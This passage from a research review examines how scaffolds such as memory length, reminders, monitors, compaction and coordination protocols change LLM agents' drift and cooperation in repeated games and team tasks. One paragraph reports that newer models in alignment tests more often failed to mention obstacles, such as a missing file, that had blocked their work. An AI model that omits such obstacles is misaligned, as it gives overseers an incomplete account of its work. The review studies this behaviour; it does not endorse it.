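- A scaffold can save examples of the agent's early behaviour and add them to later prompts. Rath's version takes them from the first 20 interactions and adds more when the agent has drifted further.
- A summarizing agent can review the last 100 interactions every 50 turns, keep the lessons and drop the rest.
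- A router, the agent that hands out work, can favour the steadier agents and reset those that drift. The reset clears an agent's accumulated context and restarts it from its original prompts.

Rath scored stability from 0 to 1 with an index of 12 measures, including how similar an agent's outputs stay, which tools it uses and how often agents agree. Over 200 interactions without a stabilizer, the index fell from 0.94 to 0.67. It ended at 0.81 with summaries, 0.84 with routing and resets, and 0.86 with early examples. With all three, it ended at 0.89, but this took 23 per cent more computation. Rath reports these gains as "drift reduction", which is the gain divided by the 0.27 points lost without a stabilizer. For summaries, it is 0.14 / 0.27, or about 52 per cent.

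All of these workflows were simulated. Rath modelled the agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and the simulation's own settings determined which answers counted as correct. The percentages are projections from those assumptions and don't show how much a stabilizer helps agents in actual use. The index also favours early examples, because it compares later behaviour with the same 20 interactions that supply them.

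The evidence on summaries comes from real products. When a coding agent's context fills up, its software replaces the older transcript with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The sessions in *ContextEcho* contained 169 compactions, and the average score fell by 0.03 points from before a compaction to after it. The researchers had decided in advance that an average change within 0.08 points would not be meaningful, so they concluded that compaction neither resets drift nor makes it worse. One likely reason is that a summary of real work still gives the model real work to read.

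A complete reset might remove the change of tone, but it would also remove what the agent knows about its task. In the same study, three models continued coding work at 25 points, either after the real session or after an unrelated one of equal length. They filled in the details of their next tool call more accurately after the real session. This advantage almost disappeared when the session's latest task differed from the one they had to continue, so it probably came from details such as file names and error messages.

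Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that an agent that keeps rewriting its memory can gradually distort facts, because each summary builds on the errors of the one before. A single compaction doesn't reveal this risk. Their paper is conceptual, so the following numbers are only for illustration. If the scaffold in a 500-round game rewrites an agent's memory every 25 rounds, and each rewrite has a 95 per cent chance of preserving a given promise, the promise has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving all 20 rewrites.

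Distortion could affect cooperation even if the agent forgot nothing important. Repeated summaries might turn "the partner defected once, after I did" into "the partner sometimes defects" and later "the partner is unreliable". An agent that then defects is responding sensibly to a false record, and its cooperation rate mostly reflects the summaries. The next section covers experiments on how visible history affects cooperation.

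### Scheduled reflection

Some scaffolds periodically interrupt an agent to have it review what it has done. This can keep the agent on course or give it a chance to change course. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated desert where 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, need water to survive. Each agent has a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a second copy that it may edit. The difference between the two copies measures drift.

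An agent can edit its profile only during reflection. Each agent scores the importance of its new memories from 1 to 10, and once the total reaches a threshold set in the scaffold, the scaffold shows the agent both profiles with some important memories and prompts it to decide whether to revise its profile. If an agent recorded one memory of importance 5 at every time step, a threshold of 40 would let it reflect every eight steps, or five times in a run of 40 steps. A threshold of 150 would allow one reflection.

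Ng and colleagues ran the simulation once at each of three thresholds, for 40 steps. At a threshold of 40, five of the 25 agents revised their identity, and the average first revision came at step 18.6. At 80, two agents did, at step 27.0 on average, and at 150, one did, at step 35. The model and the starting profiles were the same each time, so an evaluator who didn't know the threshold could easily conclude that the first group ran on a less stable model.

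The evidence is thin because only eight of 75 agent histories include a revision and each threshold was run only once. Agents also died at different rates, with 12, 17 and 10 survivors in the three runs, and dead agents can't revise. Agents with more chances to revise would plausibly revise more simply because they have more chances, but we can't estimate the size of this effect from these runs.

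The content of the agents' writing is even harder to explain. In a separate set of nine runs, 27 of 111 new moral boundaries were about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Some agents with ruthless profiles also added rules that protected others. The agents may have been reacting to scarcity, returning to habits from post-training, or taking the two profiles side by side as a hint that they should have changed. Ng and colleagues say that a control with agents that have no persona is needed to separate these explanations, but they have not yet run one.

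### Monitors that trigger a correction

A reminder on a fixed schedule arrives whether or not the agent needs it, while a monitor measures the agent's behaviour and intervenes when it has changed too much. Leins and colleagues set their monitor to trigger when the student's score moved about 4.3 symptom points from its value at turn 4. They tested it with the same full persona and short reminder that other conversations received on the fixed schedule.

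Timing the insertions with a monitor instead of a fixed schedule made no clear difference to the rate of decline. Averaged over both kinds of text, the two rates differed by 0.11 points per four turns, which is compatible with no difference. The monitor didn't reduce the number of insertions either. In a typical conversation, it triggered four with the full persona and five with the short reminder, compared with three on the schedule. A monitor also can't act until the agent has drifted.

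The content of the correction mattered much more. In another condition, a separate model read the persona, the last four messages and a list of symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. It then wrote two to four sentences telling the agent what to change in the current conversation. These instructions cut the later rate of decline by 87 per cent.

That percentage leaves out the decline before the monitor could act. Students in this condition fell from 26.6 to 18.9 points over the whole conversation. At the later rate of 0.32 points per four turns, they lost less than two of those points after turn 8, so they had lost about six before the first correction. The monitor mostly held students at the reduced level and did not restore the original one.

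Leins and colleagues acknowledge that the result may also partly reflect teaching to the test, because the monitor wrote its corrections from ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to score the outcome. The monitor also had more information than the other stabilizers and always came with adaptive timing, so the study can't show which feature made the difference.

Such a monitor, applied to cooperation, would work like a thermostat. Suppose it tells agents to cooperate more whenever their cooperation rate drops below 80 per cent. A steady rate of 80 per cent would then show that the monitor works, just as a steady room temperature shows that the heating works but reveals little about the insulation. To learn about the model, an evaluator would also need to know how many corrections the monitor made and how strong they were.

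### Stabilizers in products

Developers' documentation mostly presents these tools as ways to keep a task going. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* developer pages include guides to compaction, conversation state and mid-turn steering. Anthropic's developer guide to managing context starts from the problem of a full context window. The researchers' stabilizers aim instead to keep an agent in character or close to its early behaviour. A product's compaction can therefore keep a task going well without affecting drift, as it did in the donated coding sessions.

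That makes it hard to transfer results in either direction. Of the four experimental studies here, only *ContextEcho* tested a stabilizer as users encounter it. The others tested reminders, monitors, resets and reflection rules that the researchers wrote or simulated themselves. Products also differ. Transcripts from Claude Code produced about twice as much drift as those from Codex CLI in the same model, but the two sets came from different sessions, so the products' scaffolds may not be the cause.

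In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the new models more often failed, in two alignment tests, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It says that instructions added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

Like the monitor's corrections, these instructions target a particular behaviour, but developers wrote them in advance and they don't depend on a measurement during the run. A customer who uses Codex gets the lower rate of omissions, but someone who builds a different agent on the same model can't count on it.

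### Stable behaviour can still be wrong

Leins and colleagues warn that "stability is not validity". Their monitor compares the student with its own behaviour at turn 4. If the model played the part badly at turn 4, perhaps as a stereotype, a successful stabilizer preserves that performance. Rath's index has the same limitation, because an agent that consistently makes poor decisions from the start gets a high stability score.

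A constant rate of cooperation isn't necessarily good, and it may not reflect the agent's disposition to cooperate. An agent that cooperates in 20 per cent of rounds throughout a run is stable. Another agent might cooperate in 90 per cent of the first ten rounds because its partner has not yet defected. A stabilizer that feeds those rounds back as examples could keep the rate at 90 per cent after the partner turns hostile. The examples would then prevent the agent from responding to its partner, and an evaluator might mistake this for a strong disposition to cooperate.

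None of these four studies measured cooperation in a social dilemma. The coding sessions and the conversations about school had no other player whom the agent could exploit. Rath counted agreement and conflict between agents, but those agents shared a task and had nothing to gain by defecting.

The desert simulation came closest, since its agents can trade, talk or attack while they compete for water. But Ng and colleagues measured drift in what agents wrote about themselves, which can be a poor guide to how the agents act. In one run, an agent called Hale revised its identity five times without completing a trade.

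The missing experiment would combine a long social dilemma with the copying method from the coding study. Several models could play a repeated game for 200 rounds against a partner with a fixed strategy, and researchers would then copy each game several times. One copy would continue unchanged. Others would receive a placebo of equal length, a restatement of the payoffs, a reminder of the agent's promises, or the compaction used in a real product. Researchers would compare cooperation over the next 50 rounds, and use further copies to check whether each agent could still state the payoffs and recall its partner's moves.

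If the placebo raised cooperation as much as restating the payoffs did, the interruption alone could explain the gain. If restating the payoffs helped only agents that had forgotten them, it would seem to be repairing a memory failure. If a reminder of promises raised cooperation even among agents that remembered everything, it would be adding a motive or an instruction. Repeating the comparison with several models would show how the stabilizers' effects depend on the model. Pairing stabilized agents with a partner that never retaliates would show whether they still refrain from exploiting it when they face no penalty.

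## Experiments that change what agents remember

The number of past rounds shown in an agent's prompt is one of the easiest parts of a scaffold to change. In game theory, players can only reward or punish what they can see, so changing this number should affect cooperation.

### How much memory cooperation needs

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose both players use permanent retaliation: they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for good. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well if

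3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The prompts in *The Memory Curse* give a 99 per cent chance of another round, which is far above the threshold for sustaining cooperation in all four of its games. The threshold is 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game and 0.25 in the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, players get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. One of them can get 20 by defecting against a cooperator, so that player's threshold is (20 − 10)/(20 − 4), or 0.625. The incentives therefore allow cooperation to last in all four games but don't guarantee it, since two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

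A player needs to remember only the previous round to retaliate permanently. It cooperates only if everyone cooperated in that round, so one defection leads to mutual defection in every later round. In theory, remembering more rounds, even 80, adds nothing unless players sometimes defect by mistake and need a longer record to recognise a mistake.

Agents with no memory can't retaliate. If B can't see what A did in round 12, B's choice in round 13 can't depend on it, so A loses nothing later by defecting. Each round becomes a one-shot game in which defecting gives the higher payoff. Removing the history therefore changes the incentives as well as the information, so the resulting cooperation rate is not a neutral baseline for the model. Comparing two rounds of history with 80 isolates the effect of memory better, because agents can retaliate in both conditions.

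### From two rounds to eighty

Liu and colleagues tested seven open models in *The Memory Curse*, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. They set the history length to 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and ran every combination of model, game and length three times for up to 500 rounds. All players in a game ran on the same model and saw the same number of rounds. These are some of the average cooperation rates, in per cent:

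| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 8.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Liu and colleagues class ten of the 28 combinations of model and game as "immune", meaning that cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more whenever agents had some history, and the other 18 as "cursed". The classification is a little loose. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B counts as immune in the Trust Game although its cooperation rate fell to 90.2 per cent with ten rounds of history, and Mistral-7B counts as cursed in the same game although its rate fell only from 37.8 per cent with two rounds to 34.8 per cent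 with 80. In all 18 cursed combinations, cooperation was lower with 80 rounds of history than with two, by as much as 85 percentage points.

No model was immune in every game, and model size did not reliably predict how well cooperation held up. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma at every length above zero, but its cooperation collapsed in the other three games. At 80 rounds, the much smaller Gemma-3-12B cooperated more than GPT-OSS-120B in all three of those games.

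Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that a long record keeps old defections in view. If a partner defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, a two-round record shows at least one such defection about 2 per cent of the time, and an 80-round record about 55 per cent of the time. If the agent retaliates, its own defections then enter the record that both players see. Small early differences can grow this way, and results did become less predictable with longer records. Llama-4-Scout's standard deviation across runs of the public goods game was 0.2 points with two rounds of history and 24 points with 80. With a spread that wide, three runs give only a rough average.

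### A crowd that does best without memory

Memory also reduced cooperation in a commercial model, but in this case the agents with no memory cooperated most. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in a flat simulated space for 500 steps. At each step, the agents could move, and they played a Prisoner's Dilemma with every agent nearby. Each agent had random scores on five personality traits. Agents with no memory cooperated 89.9 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 26.0 per cent when agents could see their last interaction with each neighbour, and to 7.8 per cent when they could see the last three.

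The conflict with *The Memory Curse* is smaller than it looks, because agents with "no memory" still knew their neighbours' latest moves. The prompt always listed whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting, so this condition is closer to a history length of one than of zero. Agents could also punish a defector by moving away, which requires no memory. The fall from zero to one remembered interaction is still much steeper than any that Liu and colleagues found in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The number of agents, their ability to move and the payoffs could all have contributed to it.

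The effect of memory also depended on the personality scores. When Hishiki and colleagues left the scores out, memory still had an effect, but agents largely kept cooperating. A persona is part of the scaffold, so one part of the scaffold changed how much another part reduced cooperation. An evaluator who tested memory only on agents with personas would have overestimated its effect on the same model without a persona.

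### Replacing the record

A longer history also makes the prompt longer, and a model might simply cope badly with long prompts. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in view in the Trust Game but replaced most of them with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Only the latest few rounds were real. These are the cooperation rates, in per cent, with the ordinary two-round condition for comparison:

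| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 70 invented, 10 real | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 10.6 | 46.0 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 31.6 | 65.8 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2 | 11.6 | 70.8 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

The number of rounds stayed at 80, so the recovery must come from what the rounds contained. A second test in the Traveler's Dilemma supports this. The invented record in that test was either all high claims or a mixture of the highest and lowest claims. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B made the cooperative claim 41.8 per cent of the time after the all-high record and 3.1 per cent after the mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B made the cooperative claim every time after either record.

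The last two columns of the table show that all five models cooperated more when they saw the invented rounds than when they saw just two real rounds. This suggests that the invented rounds did more than remove the effect of old defections. The false record seems to have acted as evidence that the partner was trustworthy, or as a pattern to continue. In the terms used earlier for stabilizers, it supplied a reason to cooperate as well as removing an obstacle.

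### Written reasoning

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues told the model to reason in writing before it moved. They also repeated the experiment but told it to give only its move. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the Trust Game without written reasoning and in 6.9 per cent of rounds with it. Gemma-3-12B made the cooperative claim in the Traveler's Dilemma 100 per cent of the time without reasoning and 35.3 per cent with it.

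Those are the games in which reasoning lowered each model's cooperation most. Across all 28 combinations at 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, the same in 7 and lower in 4. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53.0 per cent of the time with reasoning and never without it. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma collapsed both with and without reasoning, so written reasoning can't be the whole cause.

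In the results without reasoning, the figures for a history length of three rounds look odd. Gemma-3-12B contributed to the public good 79.2 per cent of the time at that length and never at any other. Several other models' contribution rates also jump at that length, to near their rates with reasoning. A difference in how those games were run seems a more likely cause than a special effect of remembering a third round, so the figures for that length are weak evidence about memory.

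The instruction to reason had its most striking effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the models had no history to remember. The seven models cooperated between 3 and 82 per cent of the time with the instruction, and between 87 and 100 per cent without it. Both prompts are about as bare as a test can be. The standard prompt also includes the statement that each action will be visible to the other player in future rounds, which is false when the history length is zero.

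### Training away the effect

The same researchers counted words in the models' written reasoning. As the history grew from two rounds to 80, words about risk and betrayal stayed about as frequent, but words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, falling by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. Combinations that stayed cooperative also kept more language about the future. This is only a correlation, and a model that is about to defect would naturally write less about mutual benefit.

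To test whether reasoning about the future makes a difference, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of such reasoning from the public goods game. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation changed as follows:

| Game | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% |
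| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

The training examples came from only one of the four games, so the model had learned something general, but it's less clear what. Liu and colleagues selected examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98 per cent of forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It may even have learned to pick the label A0, which is the cooperative move in the public goods game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game. The Traveler's Dilemma is the best evidence against a learned label, because A0 is its lowest claim and the model mostly chose A3, the highest. But at some history lengths, between 12 and 25 per cent of runs of that game still collapsed into low claims.

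When copies of the trained model play each other, they hardly ever defect, so these games can't show whether the model cooperates because it expects reciprocity or would cooperate whatever its partner does. Pairing the model with a partner that always defects would distinguish the two.

The scaffold, including the prompt, the rules and the 80 visible rounds, was the same before and after training, but after training a long record no longer lowered cooperation much. The effect of memory on an agent therefore depends partly on the model's weights, which are what people want to measure when they test the model itself.

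### Partners with different memories

In the experiments described so far, every player had the same amount of memory. Liu and colleagues instead paired an agent that saw two rounds of history with one that saw 80, both running on Llama-4-Scout. In the Trust Game, the short-memory agent cooperated in 32.3 per cent of rounds and the long-memory agent in 4.2 per cent. The short-memory agent cooperated more often for all five models tested. Part of the gap may come from the payoffs, though, because the short-memory agent was always player 1 and the two roles in this game have different incentives.

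The public goods game avoids that problem because all players have the same payoffs, and its results are more mixed. With GPT-OSS-20B, a short-memory agent grouped with two long-memory agents contributed 37.7 per cent of the time, while its partners contributed 5.0 per cent of the time. But long-memory agents don't always reduce cooperation in the rest of the group. With Llama-4-Scout, groups of mixed memory contributed about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82.6 per cent for groups with only short memories and 45.8 per cent for groups with only long ones.

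### The same history after different training

If an agent's weights affect how it responds to memory, then a model's training should matter. *Coopshift* tested this on seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. From each family, Liu and colleagues took the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and an "aligned" version after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played 200 rounds, seeing up to 2 or up to 40 past rounds. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the limit rose from 2 to 40, averaged over six two-choice games:

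| Family | Base | Supervised | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| **Mean** | **−1.2** | **−8.1** | **−10.9** |

This is an interaction effect between model and scaffold, like the one in the invented example of models A and B. After the same change to the scaffold, base models lost about 1 point and aligned models about 11. Most of the difference appeared during supervised fine-tuning, but its size is uncertain because there are only seven model families. The mean and spread imply a 95 per cent interval of almost zero to about 14 points for the extra fall after supervised fine-tuning. InternLM2 showed the opposite pattern, with its base model losing the most.

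Later training can raise cooperation without removing the effect of memory. Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron family through seven stages. With 40 rounds of history, cooperation fell from 54.5 per cent in the base model to 38.7 after training on human preferences, rose to 55.9 after training to follow instructions, and ended at 54.3. Although the first and last rates are almost the same, the longer history had lowered cooperation by 6.4 points in the base model and 10.4 in the final model. An evaluator who tested only at 40 rounds would have missed this difference.

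### Cooperative or unresponsive?

The giving game already raised the possibility that base models cooperate more often because they are indifferent to the payoffs. Other games and the results for individual models help show whether this is the reason.

In one comparison, a player's net loss from each point contributed to the public good tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Base models' average contribution rate fell from 59.8 to 57.2 per cent, while aligned models' rate fell from 42.2 to 31.4 per cent. A model whose rate stays flat may still be taking the payoffs into account. With a 99 per cent chance of another round, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation at every loss tested, so a good strategist might contribute throughout.

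The individual models' results make that reading less plausible. In the giving game, where base models gave about 54 per cent of the time on average, three of the seven gave more than 80 per cent of the time at every payoff setting, two gave about 2 per cent of the time or less, and two stayed between 41 and 50 per cent. Rates near half that hardly change with the payoffs look like guessing. SmolLM2's base model cooperated more than 99 per cent of the time in each of the five symmetric two-choice games, but its claims in the Traveler's Dilemma averaged about 4 on a scale from 0, the lowest allowed, to 100, which is unlikely for a model with a general tendency to cooperate.

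A preference for one answer label could explain the pattern. In the prompts of *The Memory Curse*, A0 means cooperation in the two-choice games and the lowest claim in the Traveler's Dilemma. If *Coopshift* uses the same labels, a model that always answers A0 would appear extremely cooperative in the two-choice games and extremely uncooperative in the Traveler's Dilemma. Swapping the labels would test this explanation.

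A model that always gives the same answer also can't react to history, so the memory problem may appear to worsen partly because training made models respond to the game at all. This explanation doesn't fit OLMo, whose base model already responded to costs. In a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, it volunteered 83.4 per cent of the time when the cost of volunteering was low and 30.3 per cent when it was high. Yet a longer history barely changed its cooperation. After supervised fine-tuning, it reacted less to the cost of volunteering and much more to history. For OLMo at least, training seems to have changed the response to memory specifically.

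### Giving different models the same past

An aligned model that cooperates less at 40 rounds may be reacting more strongly to the same events, or it and its copies may have produced a worse record to react to. Liu and colleagues gave different checkpoints identical records, which helps distinguish these two explanations.

In one test, researchers either showed supervised and aligned checkpoints the records of earlier public goods games or hid them. When the models were told in the prompt that the game would probably continue, showing the records lowered contributions by 16.3 points in supervised models and 22.0 in aligned ones. Both had the same records, so aligned models appear to react more strongly to them. When the models were told that this was the last round, the order reversed, and contributions fell by 15.7 points in supervised models and 12.0 in aligned ones. Results varied so much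 between model families that this reversal could be due to chance. The test didn't include base models, so it can't explain the larger change between the base and supervised stages.

In the last round, contributing always loses points, whatever the partners did before, because no rounds follow. A player who cared only about points would therefore contribute nothing, with or without the record. The models contributed in about half of the decisions without the record and about 35 per cent with it. They were responding to the past behaviour itself, much as a person might refuse to help someone who had been unhelpful even if the two would never meet again.

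Training also mattered in the test with invented records. The prospect of further rounds increased models' restraint with a shared resource by 6 points in base models, 14 in supervised models and 25 in aligned models. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the same prospect lowered claims at every stage of training, and most in aligned models. So post-training made models respond more strongly to the prospect of further rounds in these two games, though not always by cooperating more.

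A test with no past or future rounds would miss these effects. In one-shot public goods games, aligned models contributed 8.6 points more often than supervised models, but over 200 rounds with a 40-round history, they contributed 0.8 points less often. The volunteering game shows a similar reversal, with the comparison shifting against the aligned model in all seven families.

### Choosing a memory for the test

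These results make it hard to justify a single cooperation rate for the bare model. Removing the history entirely changes the game, histories of one round and 80 rounds can produce opposite results, and no length in between is a more natural choice than the others. The model itself still affects cooperation, because different checkpoints respond differently to the same history. A curve of cooperation rates across several history lengths describes that effect better than any single rate.

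Tests of the whole agent also need to use the memory length it will have when deployed. In the Trust Game with two rounds of history, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 92.7 per cent of the time and Mistral-7B 37.8 per cent. With 80 rounds, the rates were 7.3 and 34.8 per cent. A company that chose GPT-OSS-120B based on the two-round test and then deployed it with 80 rounds of history would have chosen the less cooperative model.

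It is also unclear which history length matches a real product. Both sets of experiments by Liu and colleagues gave agents a verbatim list of moves and payoffs, whereas long-running products often keep summaries or reset the context. The results with replaced records suggest that a summary's content could matter more than its length. Even with half of the 80 rounds rewritten as mutual cooperation, three of the five models still cooperated in less than 15 per cent of rounds, and the other two in about 30 per cent. If summaries work similarly, leaving out a few old conflicts would change little, but leaving out nearly all of them could make an agent look far more cooperative than its history with that partner would justify.

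Another reason for caution is that the models are mostly small, open and older than the ones companies now run as agents, and nearly all of the games have copies of one model play each other. Copies have the same tendency to retaliate or forgive, so a small change in that tendency affects every player at once. An agent with a long memory might do much better with a partner that runs on a different model and resumes cooperating sooner, or much worse with one that exploits it.

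## Experiments that change the agent's code, instructions or rules

Besides memory, researchers have varied the code that prepares the model's input, the instructions on how to work together, and the rules of the interaction. For most of these experiments, they report points earned or tasks finished instead of a cooperation rate, so a high score doesn't always mean the agent cooperated.

### Twenty-five scaffolds on one small model

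Every team in the Concordia Contest used the same model, Gemma 2, so the contest works as an experiment on scaffolds. Twenty-five teams entered final agents, which took part in five kinds of text-based story, including choosing a pub with friends and negotiating an alliance between two villages under threat from raiders. A program called the game master, built on a language model, read what each agent tried to do, decided what happened next and worked out the scores.

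Teams practised on public scenarios for two months in late 2024. Smith and colleagues then tested the final agents on 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners. The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 was the lowest result possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. The scores measured what an agent earned for itself, but the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding outcomes that also benefited others.

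Only five entries clearly beat a baseline scaffold called the rational agent. Most did about as well or clearly worse. One team's scaffold had the model rate the possible loss from each action on a scale from 0 to 10 and pick the action with the smallest expected loss. Another switched between "expert" personalities to suit the opponents. The winner had the model look for common ground among the other agents while keeping its own expected profit in mind.

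The organisers had labelled each scenario in advance with the abilities it seemed to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was also the main ability that separated the top agents from the baseline. The better scaffolds therefore seem to have made Gemma 2 more skilled at reaching agreements, which is different from making it more willing to cooperate.

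A scaffold's measured performance also depended on its partners. The top five entries and the baseline then played one another, and the organisers rated them with Elo, which turns head-to-head results into a single number. The leader of the earlier round came last under Elo, below even the baseline, though three other ranking methods put it fourth. The entry that had been fourth in the earlier Elo ranking came first under every method.

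Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues don't give a figure for the drop, but suggest that teams may have fitted their scaffolds too closely to the practice scenarios. Other causes are possible, since some final scenarios deliberately included uncooperative partners, and participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest. Still, anyone who tunes a reminder or a memory summary on a few games should test it on games not used for tuning.

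Of the five quantities an evaluator might want, the contest mainly estimates the difference between scaffolds on one model, averaged over scenarios and partners. In the "resident" scenarios, most of the group ran on the scaffold under test, so changing the scaffold also changed the partners, and the estimate doesn't fully separate the two effects. The 0.426 is also an average over scaffolds, but teams built those scaffolds to win a contest, and they may have little in common with the ones companies use.

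The contest used only one model, so it can't show whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024 and is now far behind the models that people run as agents. It sometimes produced no useful output, and participants struggled with agents that said one thing and then did another. A scaffold that helped by working around these faults might do nothing for a current model. Some of the failed designs might also work with a current model, since they may have required more reasoning than Gemma 2 could manage.

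### Telling models how to collaborate

An experiment with several models can show whether the same scaffold helps them equally. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) is a cooking game in which agents with a shared goal coordinate in ordinary language. It scores both how they collaborate during the task and whether they finish it. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, tested models of different sizes in this game. When the scaffold gave clear instructions on how to collaborate, larger models did better, both with copies of themselves and with other models. Without such instructions, models struggled to develop their own method, and the trend did not hold.

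The experiment estimates the difference between models under one scaffold, and that difference depends on the scaffold. A plausible reason is that the instructions turn much of the task into following a procedure, which larger models are generally better at. Without a procedure, agents have to work out for themselves who asks for what and when to wait. If one company runs all the agents, it can write the procedure for them, and then their ability to follow it matters most. An agent that meets other companies' agents may not share a procedure with them.

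*CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work in teams, argues that much earlier research avoids the coordination problem by adding scaffolds or enforcing strict workflows. This is close to the stand-in objection, because a fixed workflow supplies the coordination that a test might have been meant to measure. But neither the cooking game nor a shared coding task gives an agent much reason to exploit its partner, so both are better evidence of skill at cooperating than of willingness to cooperate.

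The benefit of a team structure can also shrink as models improve. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* compared 260 configurations that had the same prompts, tools and computing budgets but different models and team structures. A single agent's performance was the best predictor of whether a team would help, and once that performance passed a certain level, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. A coordination scaffold that helps a weak model may therefore not help a strong one. This doesn't contradict the cooking study, which compared larger and smaller models within teams, not teams with single agents.

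### When helping costs nothing

A team can fail because its agents don't know how to help each other or because they choose not to. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a simulated company to tell these two causes apart. Ten agents, all running the same model, work for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold at the start. A public directory lists who has what. Agents can send unlimited messages without penalty, and a sender keeps a copy of anything it shares.

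An agent earns $10,000 in revenue for each finished task it submits. Sharing information doesn't change the sender's own revenue, so this isn't a social dilemma. The prompt also tells every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system, so an agent that follows it should always share.

The best possible result is about 200 tasks in 20 rounds, because each of the ten agents can request its missing pieces in one round and submit both tasks in the next (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A scripted team that always asked, shared and submitted finished 204 on average. This is slightly above the estimate because copies of the information gradually spread.

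Language models did much worse than the scripted team. Over five runs each, teams on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79 per cent of the scripted team's output and teams on GPT-4.1-mini averaged 6 per cent. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. General capability barely correlated with the results, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

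### Unable or unwilling?

Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the software requests every missing piece and the agents decide whether to answer, so a team that still does badly seems to be withholding information. With automatic sharing, the software answers every request truthfully, so poor results must come from failing to ask or failing to submit.

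They also tried two simple remedies without the automation. One was a three-line protocol telling agents to request everything they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as they can. The other was a $1,000 bonus for each piece an agent shared. The table gives each team's output as a percentage of the scripted team's.

| Model | Baseline | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing | Protocol | Bonus |
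|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
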